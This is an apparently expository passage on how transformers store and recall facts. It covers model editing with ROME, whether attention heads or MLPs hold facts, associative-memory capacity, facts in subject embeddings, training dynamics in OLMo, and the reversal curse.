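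The result shows that editing a layer can change a fact the layer did not store, contrary to a common inference. Suppose several middle layers together put "Italy" 3 logits ahead of "France" as the Colosseum's country. If an edit makes layer 20 add 5 logits to "France" whenever the subject is the Colosseum, the model answers "France", even though layer 20 did not contribute to the original fact and the weights behind "Italy" are unchanged. Hase and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that many layers could store a given fact and some of them happen to do so.

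This result doesn't contradict the role of MLPs at the last subject token in recall, or the finding that ROME works better at that token than at others. It even fits a conjecture by Meng and colleagues that any of the middle MLPs could hold any given fact. The result comes only from edits to MLPs in two models of up to 6 billion parameters, but the same reasoning applies to heads. Successfully editing an OV matrix to map the Colosseum to France wouldn't show that the matrix had previously mapped it to Italy.

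### Do heads store facts too?

Meng and colleagues also tried to edit attention. They fine-tuned the query, key and value matrices of all the heads in layer 33 of GPT-2 XL, allowing each weight to change by at most 0.001. The edited model produced the new fact for the original prompt but not for paraphrases. It placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but when asked what the tower was, it still described it as a symbol of France.

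This is expected if heads only transfer facts, but there are other explanations. The edit left the heads' output matrices unchanged, and heads in earlier layers could already have transferred the old fact. The editing method may also explain the result. In the paper's main experiment, fine-tuning one layer under a similar limit made the new object more probable on only 48.7% of paraphrases, about half of ROME's figure. A fairer comparison would apply a ROME-style edit to an OV matrix.

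The ablations by Elhelo and Geva and by Niwa and colleagues show that models need certain heads for recall. They do not show whether those heads store facts or only transfer ready-made answers, because either kind of head would be equally necessary.

Better evidence for storage comes from the heads that map a country's raw embedding to its capital. No other layer has processed the embedding, so the link seems to be in the head's own weights. Theoretical work shows that heads could store facts this way, but also that this test has a weakness.

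### How much one layer can store

A matrix can store many pairs of vectors at once as a sum, known as a linear associative memory:

`W = Σ_x e_xᵀ u_f(x)`

Here e_x is the vector for an input x, and u_f(x) is the vector for its answer. If all the vectors have length 1, multiplying an input by W gives

`e_x W = u_f(x) + Σ_{x'≠x} (e_x · e_x') u_f(x')`

The first term is the right answer and the sum is interference from the other pairs. There is no interference if the inputs are all at right angles, but a space of d dimensions has room for only d such vectors. Random vectors are almost at right angles, so with 1,000 dimensions and 10,000 stored pairs, the interference typically shifts a wrong answer's score by only about 0.1, while the right answer scores about 1. The matrix can therefore store ten times as many pairs as it has dimensions and still usually give the right answer.

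*Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) proves that with random vectors, the number of input-answer pairs a matrix can store can grow almost in proportion to its number of weights, as long as each input has a different answer. For a low-rank matrix, such as a head's W_OV, the number grows with the rank times d.

They then study a one-layer transformer that has to find one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant tokens and give the object. The embeddings are random and fixed. Each relation has its own set of possible answers, so no word can be both a capital and a president. They describe two ways to reach 100% accuracy:

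- **Storage in the heads.** Each head attends to certain subjects and relations, and its OV matrix maps each one to all the answers it could have. "France" raises its capital and its president, and "capital" raises every capital. Only "Paris" gets support from both.
- **Storage in the MLP.** The heads copy the subject and the relation to the final position, and the MLP maps each combination to its answer.

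Storage in the heads works much like the additive mechanism that Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia-2.8b, but it depends on each relation having its own set of possible answers. If the model also had to store people's countries of birth and death, both relations would raise the scores of all countries. Einstein's name would raise both Germany and the United States, and the two would tie. To break the tie, the relation would have to change what the heads take from his name, or an MLP would have to respond to the combination of name and relation.

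Trained models of this kind could use either type of storage. On a set of 1,024 facts, Nichani and colleagues could replace MLP parameters with attention parameters and keep accuracy near 100%, as long as attention had enough capacity to pick out the subject and relation. This shows that heads can store facts in principle. But real models have many layers, learned embeddings and names that span several tokens, and the paper leaves open whether large models store facts the same way.

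### Facts in the subject's own vector

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, get a different result by using learned embeddings, which allow a subject's vector to contain the facts itself. They also let all relations share the same answers, which would cause ties in an additive model.

In this construction, each answer has a short code, and a person's embedding is a series of these codes, perhaps one each for birthplace, occupation and language. The relation determines which code a small MLP keeps. With N subjects and R relations, the required embedding dimension is proportional to R log N. The facts are stored in the parameters of the embedding table, which has one row per subject.

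A second version has no MLP and as many heads as relations. Each head is just wide enough for one code, and the heads select facts without storing any.

| Construction | What holds the facts | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| Nichani and colleagues, attention only | OV matrices | Map the subject and relation to their possible answers |
| Nichani and colleagues, with an MLP | The MLP | Copy the subject and relation |
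| Ravfogel and colleagues, with an MLP | Subject embeddings | Bring the subject and relation together |
| Ravfogel and colleagues, attention only | Subject embeddings | Select the right fact |

#### What trained models learn

Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer models on random facts about 4,096 subjects. For 16 relations, 128 dimensions were enough with learned embeddings, but the model needed at least 512 with fixed random ones. To test what the MLP did, they froze the trained model, invented new facts and rewrote the subject embeddings to encode them. The model answered many questions about the new facts correctly. Its MLP couldn't have stored those facts, so it must have been selecting them from the embeddings.

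Errors also help to distinguish the two kinds of storage. When the embeddings were too small to hold all the facts, 78% to 84% of the wrong answers were true of the subject but belonged to a different relation, like giving someone's occupation when asked for their birthplace. At similar accuracy, such answers made up a much smaller share of the errors with fixed embeddings (39% against 84%). Subject heads make similar-looking errors, but additive storage in the heads could also explain those.

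#### Real language models

The paper's evidence for real models is only correlational. The researchers trained linear probes to predict objects from the last subject token's vector in five language models. For facts about people, the probes' mean reciprocal rank (which counts 1 when the right answer ranks first, 0.5 when it ranks second, and so on) averaged 0.44 on the input embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. Common answers and clues in the name could account for part of the 0.44, but the embeddings seem to contain some information about the objects.

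The test that feeds a raw embedding to a head shows that the embedding and the head together contain the association. It does not show how much of the association is in the head, because the embedding of "France" may already encode "Paris".

A name like "Pietro Mennea" has several tokens and no embedding of its own, so the embedding table can't fully explain how a model recalls facts about him. Earlier layers would have to build a vector that encodes those facts, and the weights that build it would hold them. Early MLPs could then store facts, as Meng and colleagues propose, and later heads could select them, as in the attention-only version of the newer theory.

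### When heads and MLPs take on their roles

Hakimi and colleagues found that the MLPs in OLMo-7B roughly kept their roles during training, while the heads that transfer facts changed. You might expect this if facts were mostly in the MLPs, but the study's method may explain part of the pattern.

OLMo learned facts about places first. Its accuracy on them reached 80% at the fifth of the 40 training snapshots, after about 104 billion tokens. Its accuracy on the names of authors, directors and chief executives didn't reach 80% until the fourteenth snapshot, after about 293 billion tokens. The right name was often among the model's ten most probable tokens before it ranked first. Nichani and colleagues prove that a simplified model goes through a somewhat similar stage, in which it at first uses only the relation and answers a question about France's capital with a random capital.

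An earlier section described how the number of active heads grew. The table shows how often heads kept their role from one snapshot to the next.

| Role of the head | Kept it | Most common change |
|---|---|---|
| Text in general | 95% | To answers across one relation (4%) |
| Answers across one relation | 72% | To text in general (11%) |
| Answers to particular facts | 48% | To inactive (29%) |
| Inactive | 96% | To answers to particular facts (3%) |

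Heads in layers 10 to 18 changed roles less than those in early and late layers.

All 32 MLPs, one per layer, contributed to answers throughout, and most had a general role. Around the seventh and eighth snapshots, when accuracy passed 80%, many specialised in answers for a single relation. MLPs that specialised usually returned to a general role later.

The definitions may make heads look less stable than they are, because a small change can give a head a new role. A head counts as a relation head if it contributes to more than 10% of a relation's answers, and each relation has only 12 to 20 facts. If a relation has 14 facts with one-token answers, a head that contributes to one of them (7%) counts as fact-specific. If it contributes to a second fact at the next snapshot (14%), it counts as a relation head.

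For MLPs, the threshold is 90% instead of 10%. Hakimi and colleagues warn that this may exaggerate how general the MLPs are, and that a whole MLP is likely to seem general because it combines many neurons. An MLP could contribute to every answer while its individual neurons changed which facts they supported. The study therefore shows when components begin to contribute to answers, but it can't show which weights hold the facts.

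### The reversal curse

Models often learn a fact in one direction only. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Some facts always had the name first, and others the description. They then asked the model new questions in both directions.

| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
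|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The model trained with the name first gave the right name no more probability than a random one when prompted with the description. Neither paraphrases nor training on other facts in both orders helped.

GPT-4 showed a similar gap on real facts. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. Given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as a success. This is weaker evidence because GPT-4's training data isn't public, and sentences that mention the parent first may be rare in it.

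#### One-way lookup as an explanation

One-way storage would produce this pattern. If a matrix holds a single association between a key k for the Colosseum and a value v for "Italy", it is

`W = kᵀ v`

The input k gives v, and any other input x gives (x · k)v, a multiple of v. When the input is the vector for Italy, the matrix can therefore raise or lower "Italy" but can't produce "Colosseum". The reverse lookup needs another entry, with Italy as the key and the Colosseum as the value. An OV matrix that maps subjects to objects has the same limitation. Meng and colleagues observed this limitation in ROME, where changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

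The explanation also fits models' ability to reverse a statement given in the prompt. The subject and object are then both in the text, so attention can find either one from the other without a stored link.

The argument is only suggestive, though, because it doesn't explain why training fails to add the reverse entry. Berglund and colleagues measured the models' answers, not their heads or MLPs. Training a model to predict the next word after "Daphne Barrington is the director of" trains it to produce the film from the name, but not the reverse. It could fail on the reverse question for that reason, whichever components store the fact.

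Later work supports the view that training contributes to the reversal curse. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports about 80% accuracy on a reversal task for GLM and 0% for Llama, which has a different training objective. A modified fine-tuning method raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order. These models did far better on reversal tasks than models given standard training with the same amount of computation.

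The architecture allows storage in both directions. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs an MLP that can supply the subject, relation or object when given the other two. The MLP needs three neurons for every pair of a subject and an answer, so the extra directions take up capacity, and there is little benefit in using it for questions that never come up in the training text.
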